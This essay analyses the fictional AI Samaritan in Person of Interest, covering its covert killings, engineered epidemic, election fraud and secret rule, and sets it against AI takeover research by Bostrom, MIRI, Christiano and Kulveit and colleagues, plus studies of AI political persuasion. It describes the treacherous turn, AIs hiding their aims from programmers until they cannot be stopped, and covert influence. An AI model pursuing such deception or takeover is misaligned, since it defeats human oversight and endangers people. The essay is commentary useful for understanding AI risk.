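The crash comes at the end of a much larger demonstration in "The Cold War" (December 16, 2014). To draw the Machine out of hiding, Samaritan takes control of New York for 48 hours, according to Apple TV's synopsis. For the first day it runs the city well. Trains are on time, the police find criminals who had long escaped them, and crime almost disappears.

Samaritan keeps some people from committing crimes by having its agents commit them first. Reese has been watching Rachel Farrow, who intends to kill her abusive husband. Greer's deputy, Jeremy Lambert, reaches her first and talks her out of it. Her husband then dies in the street of what Gizmodo's *The Most Terrible Revelation In Last Night’s Person Of Interest* describes as an "accidental" insulin overdose, which Lambert has arranged. According to Person of Interest Wiki's *The Cold War*, Samaritan also prevents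 crimes by executing the guilty without a trial. New York's crime statistics for the day would look very good, but they would leave out these deaths.

The success is also damning because it shows that Samaritan can find the people involved in ordinary murders, the "irrelevant" numbers, and step in whenever it likes. Finch's team had thought it ignored these cases. If Samaritan can intervene for a day to impress a rival, it could have been doing so since it came online.

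Lambert tells Root that Samaritan wants to talk to the Machine. When the Machine refuses, he warns her that the city is about to see life through "a less charitable looking glass." On the second day Samaritan releases private information, and New Yorkers learn one another's secrets. It also helps expose the names of people in witness protection, and Mark Watches counts seven of them dead as a result. Traffic comes to a standstill, and the police can't keep up with the violence.

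Greer believes the Machine "must learn mankind requires oversight, not coddling." The second day is meant to prove this, and The A.V. Club sees it as a demonstration of both people's capacity for evil and Samaritan's anger. Some New Yorkers do behave terribly with the information they get, but Samaritan supplied it to cause trouble, so the chaos is weak evidence of how people behave when nobody is trying to provoke them. The two days do show that the city's safety now depends on what Samaritan wants.

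The residents can't draw that conclusion, because they know only that one day went unusually well and the next was a disaster. Only the Machine, Finch's team and Samaritan's own people know that Samaritan caused both. The display gives the public no one to blame, but it is an effective threat because it reaches the few people who could resist.

The Machine finally agrees to talk. Root speaks for it at a school in New Rochelle, and Gabriel speaks for Samaritan. Neither superintelligence persuades the other, and Samaritan promises to destroy the Machine.

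### The market crash

Samaritan then breaks into the New York Stock Exchange's systems and plants a virus to set off a crash. Unlike the two days in New York, this threatens people all over the country. Because crashes also happen without an ASI, investors who are losing money cannot tell the attack from an ordinary panic.

In "If-Then-Else" (January 6, 2015), Finch, Root, Reese and Detective Fusco go to the stock exchange to install software that will steady the market. Samaritan expected this, and its operatives trap them inside. The Machine simulates their possible escapes in seconds and picks a route with roughly a 2 percent chance of survival.

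Shaw is on a subway train with an exchange manager who has a security code the others need. A man on the train is threatening to blow himself up. She talks him down, sends the code to Root and then goes to the exchange, where she holds off Samaritan's operatives so her friends can leave. Martine shoots her several times as the elevator doors close on the others.

Gizmodo later calls the episode's events a flash crash, a sudden and usually brief collapse in prices, so the damage to the economy is probably limited. Samaritan still gains, since it has captured Shaw and has something to impress the chief of staff with. The team's resistance leaves no lasting public trace either.

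### Maple, the town run as an experiment

In "M.I.A." (February 3, 2015), Root and Reese's search for Shaw takes them to Maple, a fictional town in upstate New York that Samaritan governs far more closely than the rest of the country. Most of the town depends on Carrow, a company Samaritan secretly runs. People lose their jobs if they ask too many questions, and their neighbors have learned not to ask any.

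For example, an anonymous caller asked the local doctor for advice during a craniotomy, an operation that opens the skull. The doctor was alarmed but did not report the call, because he knew what happened to people who made trouble for Carrow. Samaritan only has to control Maple's main employer and let a few people serve as warnings, rather than threaten everyone in town.

The mayor, Leslie Thompson, has more to fear. She enforces Samaritan's rule but is also its prisoner, and she receives her instructions by email, along with death threats. When Samaritan's enemies Root and Reese kidnap her, she tells them that she supposedly died in Pittsburgh and then woke up in Maple with a pacemaker. They don't entirely believe her, and Root drives a drill through her hand to make her say more, though she knows very little.

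Finch works out that Maple is an "ant farm". Samaritan makes the residents happy, then changes their circumstances and studies how they react. Inside the Carrow factory, Root and Reese find that it is making transponders to track the townspeople. They also find Delia Jones, a secretary from the stock exchange, who is one of several people with experimental implants in their brains. She is the woman whom witnesses had mistaken for Shaw. (Shaw is alive, but Greer is holding her somewhere else.)

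In Maple, Samaritan's secret rule comes closest to providing what it promises. People have work and, until the experiment changes, are content, but they have no say in how long this will last. After Root and Reese break into the factory, Samaritan abandons Maple, and without Carrow the town will almost certainly collapse. Jones gets a new identity and a chance to start again, while the people she leaves behind lose their livelihoods and have nobody to ask why.

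## Who counts as a "deviant", and what happens to them?

Samaritan keeps a file on everyone it can see. The label in the file determines whether Samaritan ignores a person, gives them orders or has them killed. Nobody outside its organization can read these files, and most people don't know they exist.

### Labels and mandates

Person of Interest Wiki lists Samaritan's main labels for people. A *threat* works against Samaritan's mandates, a *deviant* departs from social norms, and an *asset* works for Samaritan. People it has no reason to bother with are *irrelevant*. The Machine instead uses that word for ordinary murders, as opposed to terrorism. Season 5 adds *potential obstructionist*, for somebody who might get in the way. Soave's *Man vs. Machine vs. Machine* reduces the scheme to assets and threats, which leaves out most of the population but fairly describes the choices open to anyone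 who attracts Samaritan's attention.

To profile someone, Samaritan goes through their medical records, internet activity, relationships and favorite phone apps. If it considers the person a threat, it then displays a single on-screen card with their name and location, what it has observed, what it concludes and what it recommends doing.

Once Samaritan is online, its dominant mandate is national security and its auxiliary mandate is its own survival. According to the wiki, Samaritan interprets both loosely and has other goals, called "primary operations", that fall under neither.

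Although the auxiliary mandate is supposed to come second, it greatly widens the dominant one. Samaritan is the government's only source of terrorism intelligence, so it can treat any danger to itself as a danger to the country. And because it rules in secret, people can endanger it just by learning something true, as Simon Lee did when he checked the election figures. Yasin Said and his friends had only written software for Samaritan, but it framed them as terrorists, as Person of Interest Wiki's *Cast and Characters* confirms. At first, Control thought killing them served the dominant mandate.

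### Deviance without crime

Viewers first see the labels at the end of season 3, when Samaritan comes online and the screen shows people from its point of view. According to io9, the conduct it flags includes looking at pornography, making anti-government statements and downloading pirated movies. The Machine would have ignored all of these. Piracy is illegal but hardly a national security matter, adults can generally look at pornography lawfully, and the US Constitution protects their right to criticize the government.

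According to TV Tropes, more than 20 million Americans count as deviant, or about one in sixteen. io9 describes Samaritan's first move as drawing up a hit list of deviants, but TV Tropes puts the number marked for elimination only in the thousands. The few deviants whose names appear on screen meet different fates. The New York police arrest a man called Umarov during the 24-hour trial, while Samaritan only tracks an Alan B. Henderson. Jeremy Lambert shoots one member of Vigilance, and the police shoot another.

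It is also unclear whose norms Samaritan is applying. io9 doubts that Arthur Claypool would have designed it this way and guesses that Samaritan built a moral code from what the government and Decima fed it. Finch later accuses Greer of corrupting Claypool's code, but Greer denies it.

Samaritan notices unusual behavior as well as behavior it disapproves of. When Root impersonates a woman it is watching, it detects the change in her routine and biometrics. This is why Finch's team has to live so carefully after season 3. Their new identities turn them from threats into "irrelevant" people overnight, although their aims haven't changed. They stay safe only while they act like the people in their files. Shaw becomes a threat again as soon as Martine finds her.

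### The Correction

For most of season 4, Samaritan removes people a few at a time. In the last two episodes it carries out the Correction, a coordinated round of killings. Control spends both episodes trying to stop the Correction, but she is mistaken about what it is.

In "Asylum" (April 28, 2015), Control abducts Shelly Spencer, a schoolteacher in the Washington area, and fakes her death with another woman's body and a car bomb. During the interrogation, according to Person of Interest Wiki's *Asylum*, Control believes Spencer has been giving Samaritan's orders to one of Control's own agents, and she shoots him in front of Spencer. Spencer insists she is only a teacher who wants to get home to her children. Samaritan has advised her to talk about them because Control lost her own mother young. Spencer drops the act when Control produces a photograph of her in the White House.

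Spencer reveals that Samaritan is planning a "Correction", and Control finds the date, May 6, in her day planner. Spencer compares it to the destruction of Sodom and Gomorrah, when Lot's wife turned into a pillar of salt for looking back. Spencer tells Control that she can survive if she doesn't interfere, and that she is already good at closing her eyes to the truth, but Control shoots Spencer too.

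Control takes all this to mean a terrorist attack, and in "YHWH" (May 5, 2015) she finds evidence for one. Her subordinate Schiffmann tells her that a house in Washington is off-limits to intelligence agents because of a memo from Control, which Control never wrote. Control and her field agent, Devon Grice, break in and find that someone has been making bombs there. Senator Garrison refuses to cut off Samaritan's feeds, so Control clones his phone, uses it to lure Greer to a meeting and holds him at gunpoint. The Supreme Court is due to hear arguments on government surveillance the next day, so Control decides it must be the target and sends Grice to evacuate the building and find the bomb.

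According to Person of Interest Wiki's *YHWH*, there is no bomb, and Greer laughs and explains that such an attack would have drawn attention to Samaritan. He says that killing a hundred or so people is an empty act, but killing the right people can accomplish a great deal. Samaritan tells Control in a message on a monitor that this was a test. She has failed it, and by calling on the people she trusted, she has also shown Samaritan which of them would act against it. Grice has already been shot dead, Schiffmann dies by lethal injection, and Samaritan has other disloyal agents killed. Greer's men put a black bag over Control's head and take her away.

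That same night in New York, Samaritan goes after two gang leaders. Carl Elias runs the city's established crime families and has sometimes helped Finch's team. Dominic Besson leads the Brotherhood, a newer gang that has been trying to take over from Elias. The police have just arrested both men, and Detective Fusco is riding with them when a truck sent to free Elias knocks their vehicle onto its roof. Dominic climbs out, kills Elias's rescuer and aims at Elias, but Fusco makes him drop the gun. A sniper then shoots both prisoners but not Fusco. Dominic dies, while Elias secretly survives until one of Samaritan's agents kills him the following season.

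Greer says all these people are on one list because they are "disruptors, outliers" and the "disloyal", the "grit in the gears", as quoted in TVLine's *Person Of Interest EPs Talk Finale's 'Insidious' Corrections*. The gang leaders and the officials have very little in common morally. Elias, Dominic and Control have had people murdered, but Grice dies for trying to save a court from a bomb. All of them are followed or relied on by other people, and Samaritan can't count on their obedience.

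Spencer's Bible story fits the list surprisingly well. The people of Sodom die for their wickedness, but Lot's wife dies because she looked.

The test is particularly unfair to the officials. Samaritan plants evidence of an imminent terrorist attack, then has the people who try to prevent it killed under its auxiliary mandate, even though they were carrying out its dominant one. An official could have passed only by ignoring the bomb, which no one should want a counterterrorism agency to do.

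The A.V. Club calls the plan "systemic, but very vague" and argues that its victims deserved justice for their crimes. A trial would have had to distinguish Dominic's murders from Grice's disobedience, but Samaritan's purposes didn't require that distinction.

The public doesn't learn that the deaths are connected. The police and the FBI suspect Fusco of shooting the two gang leaders. Soon afterward, Samaritan kills Joseph Soriano, a law enforcement officer, by triggering a heart attack through his pacemaker. Jonathan Nolan told TVLine that the writers wanted to ask whether people would ever know if someone had used their information to "subtly reorder things" around them.

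### The bodies in the tunnel

Fusco comes closer than anyone else on the police force to finding out. In season 5 he works through a board of missing persons, although Finch and Reese still haven't told him that either superintelligence exists.

One of the missing is a researcher named Krupa, whom Samaritan had killed because of her work. In "ShotSeeker" (May 17, 2016), her friend Ethan Garvin, who analyzes data from the police's gunshot detectors, keeps looking into her disappearance. Samaritan tampers with the detectors to set up a confrontation in which the police will shoot him. Finch and Root save him by publishing Krupa's research, which leaves Samaritan with no reason to silence him. Samaritan also labels Fusco a potential obstructionist because he has asked about the case.

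In the next episode, Fusco's search leads him to a tunnel that is about to be demolished. He finds many of the missing people dead there, including Krupa and Bruce Moran, a childhood friend of Elias's who had been trying to find out who shot Elias. Samaritan's agents set off the explosives while Fusco is still inside, and he is badly hurt.

The bodies are found in ".exe" (June 14, 2016). TVmaze's *exe Recap* reports about a dozen and says the newspapers blame a serial killer. Martin LeRoux, an FBI agent who also works for Samaritan, takes over the case, then knocks Fusco out and drives him to the river. LeRoux admits killing the people in the tunnel, says it had to be done and explains that Fusco will pass for another of the serial killer's victims.

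The story would probably have held, because a serial killer would explain why a dozen people with no obvious connection are dead, and LeRoux, the murderer, is in charge of the investigation. Fusco tells LeRoux that he wants no part of a world where LeRoux is the good guy. He is then shot, but he is wearing a bulletproof vest and overpowers LeRoux.

### The influenza outbreak

In "Reassortment" (May 24, 2016), Samaritan harms people who have done nothing to attract its attention. The title refers to the exchange of genes between two flu viruses that infect the same cell. Samaritan has engineered a dangerous strain from bird flu and human flu, and it uses James Ko to carry the virus into a New York hospital, where he dies. Jeff Blackwell, an ex-convict whom Samaritan has recently recruited, goes in to infect others and injects a nurse and Fusco. Root finds a cure that saves them both, though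 the nurse has permanent kidney damage. The virus infects many other people and kills several.

The outbreak at first looks like an elaborate way to murder a few people in one hospital. After doctors contain it, Blackwell's handler, Mona, reveals that it has still succeeded, because the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention is now requiring everyone to get vaccinated and Samaritan will use the program to collect their DNA. TV Tropes describes the superflu as created "just to get DNA samples from everyone in America."

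People have good reason to cooperate because the disease is real and dangerous. The CDC can issue the order in good faith. Someone who would never give a genetic sample to a surveillance program might give one to a clinic during an epidemic.

It is much less certain why Samaritan wants the DNA. Person of Interest Wiki says that Mona mentions the purpose only vaguely and that it remains unknown. Greer gives a strong hint in ".exe" when he tells Finch that a catastrophe he calls the Great Filter is coming and that Samaritan is building an ark. Telltale TV's *Person of Interest Review* (2016) takes the ark to be for the parts of humanity that Samaritan considers worthy. Samaritan could use the DNA to choose them, but no scene shows it doing so, and a genetic database would also help it identify people.

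If Samaritan does mean to select people by their DNA, its standard has moved even further from crime. People can stop downloading movies or keep their opinions to themselves, but they can't change their genes.

### A secret standard with no appeal

Someone who wants to stay out of trouble has no way to learn what Samaritan counts against them, and it can change its standard without telling anyone. Terrorists who knew what Samaritan looks for could avoid doing it, which is a reason to hide methods of detection, as the police do, but not the rules themselves. The closest anyone comes to being told the rules is Spencer's advice to Control, which amounts to staying out of Samaritan's way.

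Nobody can appeal, either. Lee and Garvin escape because Finch's team makes killing them pointless, not because anyone reviews their cases. Samaritan also makes mistakes that it can't detect. After Root tampers with its servers, it lists seven of its enemies as irrelevant. Sabotage caused this error, but an innocent person with a false entry in their file would have no way to correct it, and would probably never know it was there.

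Samaritan also judges cases in which it is the accused. Any government may defend itself against sabotage, but Samaritan treats an investigation of its conduct as an attack. Fusco is in more danger as he collects more evidence of murder. If Samaritan wants to govern well, this hurts it too, because it keeps killing the people most likely to notice when it is wrong.

In ".exe", the Machine shows Finch how this might have gone if he had never built it. In one scene, a security analyst named Henry Peck discovers illegal mass surveillance and reports it to what he thinks is a government oversight office. Shaw, still a government assassin in this version, hears him out and shoots him. When her partner asks how she can be sure he was guilty, she replies that the intelligence is never wrong. In another scene, Garrison tells Greer that some of his colleagues think Samaritan has exceeded its mandate,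 and Greer has Root get rid of him. Mark Watches sees these scenes as a world where merely questioning Samaritan gets people killed. They are only simulations, and the Machine wants Finch to destroy Samaritan, but Control and Fusco have already been treated much the same way in the story's real world.

### The defense that few people died

Samaritan's side answers the charge of killing in the same episode. Greer shows Finch the good that Samaritan has done. Travers, another of its people, says they have killed only a small minority, and Greer adds that they are dragging humanity to a higher plane. Travers's claim may well be true, though whether lives saved could justify the killings is a separate question. Even thousands of deaths would be a tiny share of the population, and most of the 20 million deviants are presumably still alive.

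Finch cannot check how many people Samaritan has killed, because it passes the killings off as heart attacks, accidents, counterterrorism and the work of a serial killer. Only the people arguing for its rule could count them.

Greer told Control that killing a hundred people at random achieves nothing and that the point is to kill the right ones, so the small number isn't a sign of mercy, either. A few deaths are enough if they include the official who could cut off the feeds and the detective who is looking for the bodies. Travers also counts only the dead, so his minority leaves out the nurse with damaged kidneys and Shaw, whom Samaritan kept prisoner and put through more than 7,000 simulations to make her betray her friends.

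## Is Samaritan's rise a soft takeover as researchers describe one?

Jonathan Nolan and Greg Plageman thought of Samaritan's rise as a takeover that most people would never notice. They explained the idea in *Forget Skynet*, an io9 interview published in January 2015, on the day "Control-Alt-Delete" aired. (Skynet is the AI that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films.) Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were warning about AI at the time, and Nolan said he liked to ask, "What if it already happened?"

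Nolan's argument is mostly about people. He said they used to see the hand of a god in the weather and now know better. An AI that subtly interfered with markets or politics would benefit, because hardly anyone would look for a hidden will behind events. Nolan also thought people had grown so used to conspiracy theories that they might refuse to believe in a real conspiracy of this size. While Samaritan and the Machine fight, "the rest of the world sees chaos".

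Season 5 tests this with Max Greene, who hosts a conspiracy show. According to *And how will I remember you?* (2016), a blog essay on the series, Greene discovers secret patterns in the airwaves that activate Samaritan's operatives. He insists on telling his audience, and one of the operatives kills him. His listeners, it says, are unlikely to act on what he told them.

Researchers have described several ways people could lose control to AI without a war. Their accounts differ most on whether anyone, human or machine, has to plan it.

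### Hiding until nobody can resist

*Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, gives the best-known account of a planned AI takeover. It was published the same year Samaritan came online. Bostrom divides the takeover into four phases. First, researchers build a "seed AI", a program that can improve its own design. In the second phase, the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and its intelligence rises very quickly. In the third, covert preparation, it makes a long-term plan and hides its aims from its programmers so they won't shut it down. In the final phase, it is strong enough to act openly, and it may begin by killing anyone who could oppose it.

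*Superintelligence 8*, Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group, lists the six "superpowers" that Bostrom thinks would help an AI take over: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, making money and improving its own intelligence. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilization combined can do in that field.

Bostrom calls an AI's switch from cooperation to attack a *treacherous turn*. In *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book, he imagines researchers testing an AI in a closed environment. It behaves well, and better as it gets smarter, so they conclude that smarter AI is safer and let it out. But an AI with dangerous aims would have good reason to behave well while it was weak, so the researchers can't tell from these tests whether their AI is dangerous.

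The AI need not be deceptive from the start. In another of Bostrom's examples, an AI has the goal of making a project's sponsor happy, and at first it does this by being helpful and making money. Eventually it becomes clever enough to realize that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better, and it hides this idea until nobody can stop it.

*What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, also predicts that an ASI would avoid alarming anyone until it was confident of winning. Any visible action before then would probably be meant to sow chaos or distract important people. The ASI could get human help just by paying a stranger on the internet to do a task, without revealing its purpose or that an AI was involved. Yasin Said and his friends take such a job when they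 write software for Samaritan.

### Losing control without a plot

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes two problems that develop gradually. He doubts that an AI catastrophe will begin with a powerful, malicious AI taking its creators by surprise.

In Christiano's first scenario, AI becomes very good at reaching goals that are easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and see which ones work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick measurement can show whether the help was good. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap in difficulty. A police force with powerful AI could improve its figures by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints, and people would feel safer without being safer. People would also get richer for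 a while, so well-informed observers could honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong, and there might never be a time when everyone agreed that something was.

The second scenario involves AI systems that seek influence. Developers train AI by keeping whatever scores well, and a system that seeks influence will score well because doing its job is a good way to gain influence. Testing for good behavior may only teach such a system to appear well behaved. At first it is useful and seems harmless. Later, a war or a serious cyberattack could make many automated systems fail at once, when people depend on them too much to recover.

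Christiano also considers a quieter ending, in which "military leaders might issue an order and find it is ignored". The leaders still have their titles, but their orders go through automated systems that no longer obey them, and any response would have to go through the same systems.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose control even if no AI ever sought power. They think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work and thought to function. They think this need matters more than we realize, because we have never seen what happens when it is gone.

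The economy is their clearest case. Most people have money to buy coffee because somebody needs their work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy, and workers' pay has stayed at around 60 percent of it for more than a century. If AI did the work more cheaply, most people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to make what those people want.

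States need people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers, police and officials. A government funded by taxes from AI companies would be more like an oil state, which can neglect its citizens because it doesn't depend on them for money. With automated security forces, it would also have fewer employees who could refuse an order. Very harmful ideas have tended to die out with the communities that adopted them, but AI could keep spreading such ideas without human believers.

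People might see this happening and still be unable to stop it. A company that kept humans in charge would lose business to one that didn't, and countries would face the same pressure from their rivals. Remedies could also move the problem elsewhere. For example, if the government paid everyone an income to replace lost wages, people would rely heavily on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could be effectively irreversible. They also say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it, and that making each AI do what its designers intend would not be enough.

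### How closely Samaritan fits

| | Samaritan | Bostrom | *What failure looks like* | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent or many | One, with one serious rival | One | Many AI systems | Many AI systems, companies and governments |
| Deception | Constant, by Samaritan and by Decima | The AI hides its aims until it is strong | Systems learn to look helpful, and good figures hide failures | Not necessary |
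| Human helpers | Loyal agents, blackmailed recruits and many people who don't know whom they serve | Programmers and others whom the AI manipulates | Owners and users who find the systems useful | Almost everyone who chooses AI over human work |
| Violence | Selective killings under cover | Possibly mass killing in the open phase | Possible but not necessary | Not necessary, though people could end up without the means to live |
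| Public awareness | Almost none | Little until the open phase | A vague sense that something has gone wrong | People may notice and still fail to stop it |
| Reversibility | Samaritan's destruction ends its rule | Very unlikely once the AI has a decisive advantage | Impossible after a large enough failure | Effectively none |

Bostrom's account fits Samaritan best. Samaritan is a single AI that hides its aims, gathers resources and manipulates people until they can't easily stop it. It also shows some skill in most of the areas on Bostrom's list, since it hacks a stock exchange, engineers a virus, buys shares in companies worldwide and persuades people to serve it.

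But the deception that gets Samaritan into power is Greer's. Samaritan's higher reasoning is switched off during the 24-hour trial, so it can't be pretending to be harmless. Senator Garrison makes the mistake Bostrom warns about when he trusts a successful test, but more careful testing might not have saved him, because he also needed to investigate the people offering him Samaritan. And Samaritan never has to escape from human control, because Greer asks for its orders as soon as it is fully online.

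Samaritan also never reaches Bostrom's open phase. It kills officials and starts an epidemic about a year into its rule, but it still takes care to disguise what it has done. Bostrom thinks only that an AI *could* stop hiding once it was strong enough, so this doesn't contradict him. One of his main predictions in *Superintelligence* about how a superintelligence would behave also applies only "in the absence of intellectual peers" and of effective safety measures people set up beforehand. Samaritan has a peer in the Machine, and Root's altered servers are a modest safety measure. Samaritan has good reason to stay hidden while an enemy that might defeat it survives.

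The takeover MIRI describes is faster than Samaritan's and could end in human extinction. MIRI expects an ASI to need human help only until it has built its own machinery, which wouldn't take long, whereas Samaritan still relies on human snipers and couriers after more than a year in power. If Greer's talk of an ark means what it seems to, Samaritan also plans to keep at least some people alive.

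Christiano's essay fits Control's situation better than Samaritan's. When Samaritan's representative reassigns her agents without her knowledge, her position closely resembles that of the military leaders in Christiano's example. The flattering crime figures from Samaritan's first day in charge of New York also resemble those of the police force in his essay.

Samaritan otherwise differs from Christiano's scenario, which involves many systems that people use openly throughout the economy. Samaritan is one secret system with a plan. Christiano considers the sudden AI takeover a caricature, but he says events would look more like it if AI improved fast enough. Samaritan fits that picture fairly well, since it goes from a pair of stolen drives to governing a country within a few months.

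*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, imagines a society that looks a lot like Samaritan's America. In that society, crime falls and public services improve. Elections continue, but politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and what the laws mean. Governor Dawson resembles these politicians when he repeats on television what Greer has told him.

The two societies lose control in different ways. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which sorts AI dangers by their features, classes gradual loss of control as unintentional. It describes a process involving many agents, none of which causes the loss through a single defining event. Samaritan's takeover is deliberate and has an identifiable moment when Greer hands over command.

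When the Machine's copy destroys Samaritan in the finale, people can go on running the country because they still do nearly all the work, pay the taxes and staff the police. Its destruction doesn't bring back the dead or remove the 58 politicians who owe their jobs to Samaritan. Shutting down one company's AI could not end gradual disempowerment, because its competitors would still have theirs and the pressure to use AI would be as strong as before.

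Samaritan also gets around a protection that Kulveit and colleagues hope to keep, which is that human soldiers and officials can refuse orders. They worry that AI will replace these people. Samaritan leaves them in their jobs and keeps them from learning anything that would make them refuse. Devon Grice kills Samaritan's former programmers because he believes they are terrorists. Jeff Blackwell, the ex-convict who spreads the flu virus, is at first given hopeful promises and misleading information, and is then blackmailed. A country could be open to this kind of takeover even with a human being in every important post.

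*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual accounts, including Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, for assuming that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. If progress stalled, institutions might still need people, and the process could stop partway. Samaritan's takeover doesn't depend on continued progress, but it does require one extraordinarily capable system.

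### Can AI change how people vote?

Samaritan wins the New York governorship through fraud and murder. An AI could also try to win elections legally, by talking to voters, and researchers have tested how well this works.

The largest study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a set of statements on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

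The models moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that a model with the most persuasive combination of training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. A month after participants talked with OpenAI's GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained. Conversation was also more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41 percent for GPT-4o and 52 percent for GPT-4.5.

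Personalization helped surprisingly little. Hackenburg and colleagues gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and trained others on personal details such as age and party, but this added only about 0.4 points on average. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear advantage for interactive messages, which conflicts with the British study. That study was very large and found the advantage with two different models, so its result on conversation probably deserves more weight.

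These findings should lower our estimate of how much Samaritan's files would help it persuade people by argument alone. But Samaritan mostly uses the files in other ways, such as choosing which unstable employee to have fired or what to blackmail a recruit with. Experiments on political opinions don't test these uses.

Giving people a lot of information did help. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence made it 27 percent more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. But with these instructions, only 62 percent of the claims made by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive setup, nearly 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling a model to make things up didn't make it significantly more convincing.

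Lin and colleagues studied real elections in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, which *Nature* published the same week. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), 2,306 Americans said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024, then talked with a chatbot that supported one of the two. The researchers ran similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland.

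People changed their minds less in this study than in the British one. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on both papers, put the American effect at around 2 to 3 points out of 100, with about a third of it remaining a month later. The chatbots had more influence on people who opposed their candidate than on existing supporters. On a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, the effect was more than 10 points. Voters probably had firmer opinions about Trump and Harris than about psychedelics, which would explain the difference. By comparison, Vargiu and Nai estimate that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point.

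Neither study measured votes, and both took place under unusually favorable conditions, since participants had agreed to take part and no opposing side competed for their attention. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long, detailed political arguments with an AI outside a survey. But the newest models they tested date from spring 2025, and today's are considerably more capable. The researchers estimated that ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points, but two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart.

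The participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, but Samaritan's targets wouldn't know this. A newer experiment, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, suggests that this could matter. ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions in three rounds of conversation, and it was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased. A hidden AI that spoke through a governor or a helpful app would avoid some of that suspicion. The app would probably be more useful, because a governor on television can't talk with each viewer.

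### Persuading voters and altering the count

To turn Governor Murray's expected 52 to 48 win into a defeat by the same margin, Samaritan would have had to persuade 4 out of every 100 voters to change sides.

Suppose, generously, that one point on the researchers' scales means one voter in a hundred changes sides. The 2 to 3 points in the American experiment would then be too few to change the result, even if every voter in New York talked with the chatbot. The most persuasive setup in the British study could change it by reaching about a quarter of voters just before the election. If the conversations happened a month earlier and 40 percent of the effect remained, it would have to reach more than 60 percent of voters. Murray's campaign could also use its own chatbot.

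So persuasion might decide a close election, but it couldn't reliably produce a particular result in 58 races. Fraud gives Samaritan more control, but it isn't easy on this scale either. If Samaritan only got rid of votes for Murray, it would have to erase or prevent nearly 8 out of every 100 votes in the state, or about 15 percent of his total. Several million people vote in New York, so that comes to hundreds of thousands of votes, while Lee notices only that thousands are missing. Switching votes from Murray to Perez would take about half as many, but the count still wouldn't match how people voted.

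That mismatch reveals the fraud to Lee, and a recount of paper ballots could have proved it. If an AI had persuaded the same people to vote for Perez, she would really have won, and both the exit polls and a recount would have matched the original count. Persuasion helps an AI stay hidden because it leaves no false result to discover.

Nolan himself later came to worry about something similar. In Semafor's *Jonathan Nolan’s ‘Person of Interest’ predicted AI. Westworld is helping build it* (2025), he declines to call the show prophetic. In a 2024 interview quoted in the article, he predicted that AI's manipulation of social media and public sentiment "is going to be a disaster". He said he was afraid of people misusing these technologies or being misled by them. Either could happen without an AI that has plans of its own.

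### Is Samaritan too capable and too unified?

Samaritan runs elections, companies, a town and a counterterrorism program at the same time, and almost nobody finds out. It is reasonable to doubt that any system, however intelligent, could do this.

In her notes, Grace quotes a similar criticism of Bostrom by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. Bostrom assumes that a large gain in intelligence would bring a similarly large gain in power, citing the power humans gained from slightly larger brains. Davis replies that much larger increases in brain size came earlier in evolution without such a gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, and Davis asks what would follow if an elephant and a mouse were the better comparison.

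The show partly agrees with Davis. Samaritan can't see the country until the government gives it the feeds, and seven altered servers are enough to hide its worst enemies from it. It has much of its power because people have given it access and don't know they have an opponent. That makes its influence over the government more believable than its success in keeping everything secret. Lee, Claire Mahoney, Said and Greene all learn part of the truth within about two years, and each new operation creates more people who might talk.

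The science-fiction novelist Peter Watts, in *Person of Interest* (2015), called the series perhaps "the most consistently well-thought-out and rewarding exploration of artificial intelligence" he had seen, though he had plenty of complaints about its dialogue and weekly cases. He mainly admired its portrayal of the Machine as an intelligent mind unlike a human one. A show can get that right and still exaggerate what such a mind could accomplish.

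Samaritan's unity is harder to defend, and Nolan himself had doubts about a single dominant AI. He told io9 that people wrongly imagine superintelligence arriving in one dramatic event that produces one machine. Life on Earth, he said, began as "an explosion of different forms", and AI might begin the same way. He suggested that Samaritan might want to destroy its rivals early or cultivate them. In "Nautilus", Samaritan destroys Silverpool's competing project before it is finished.

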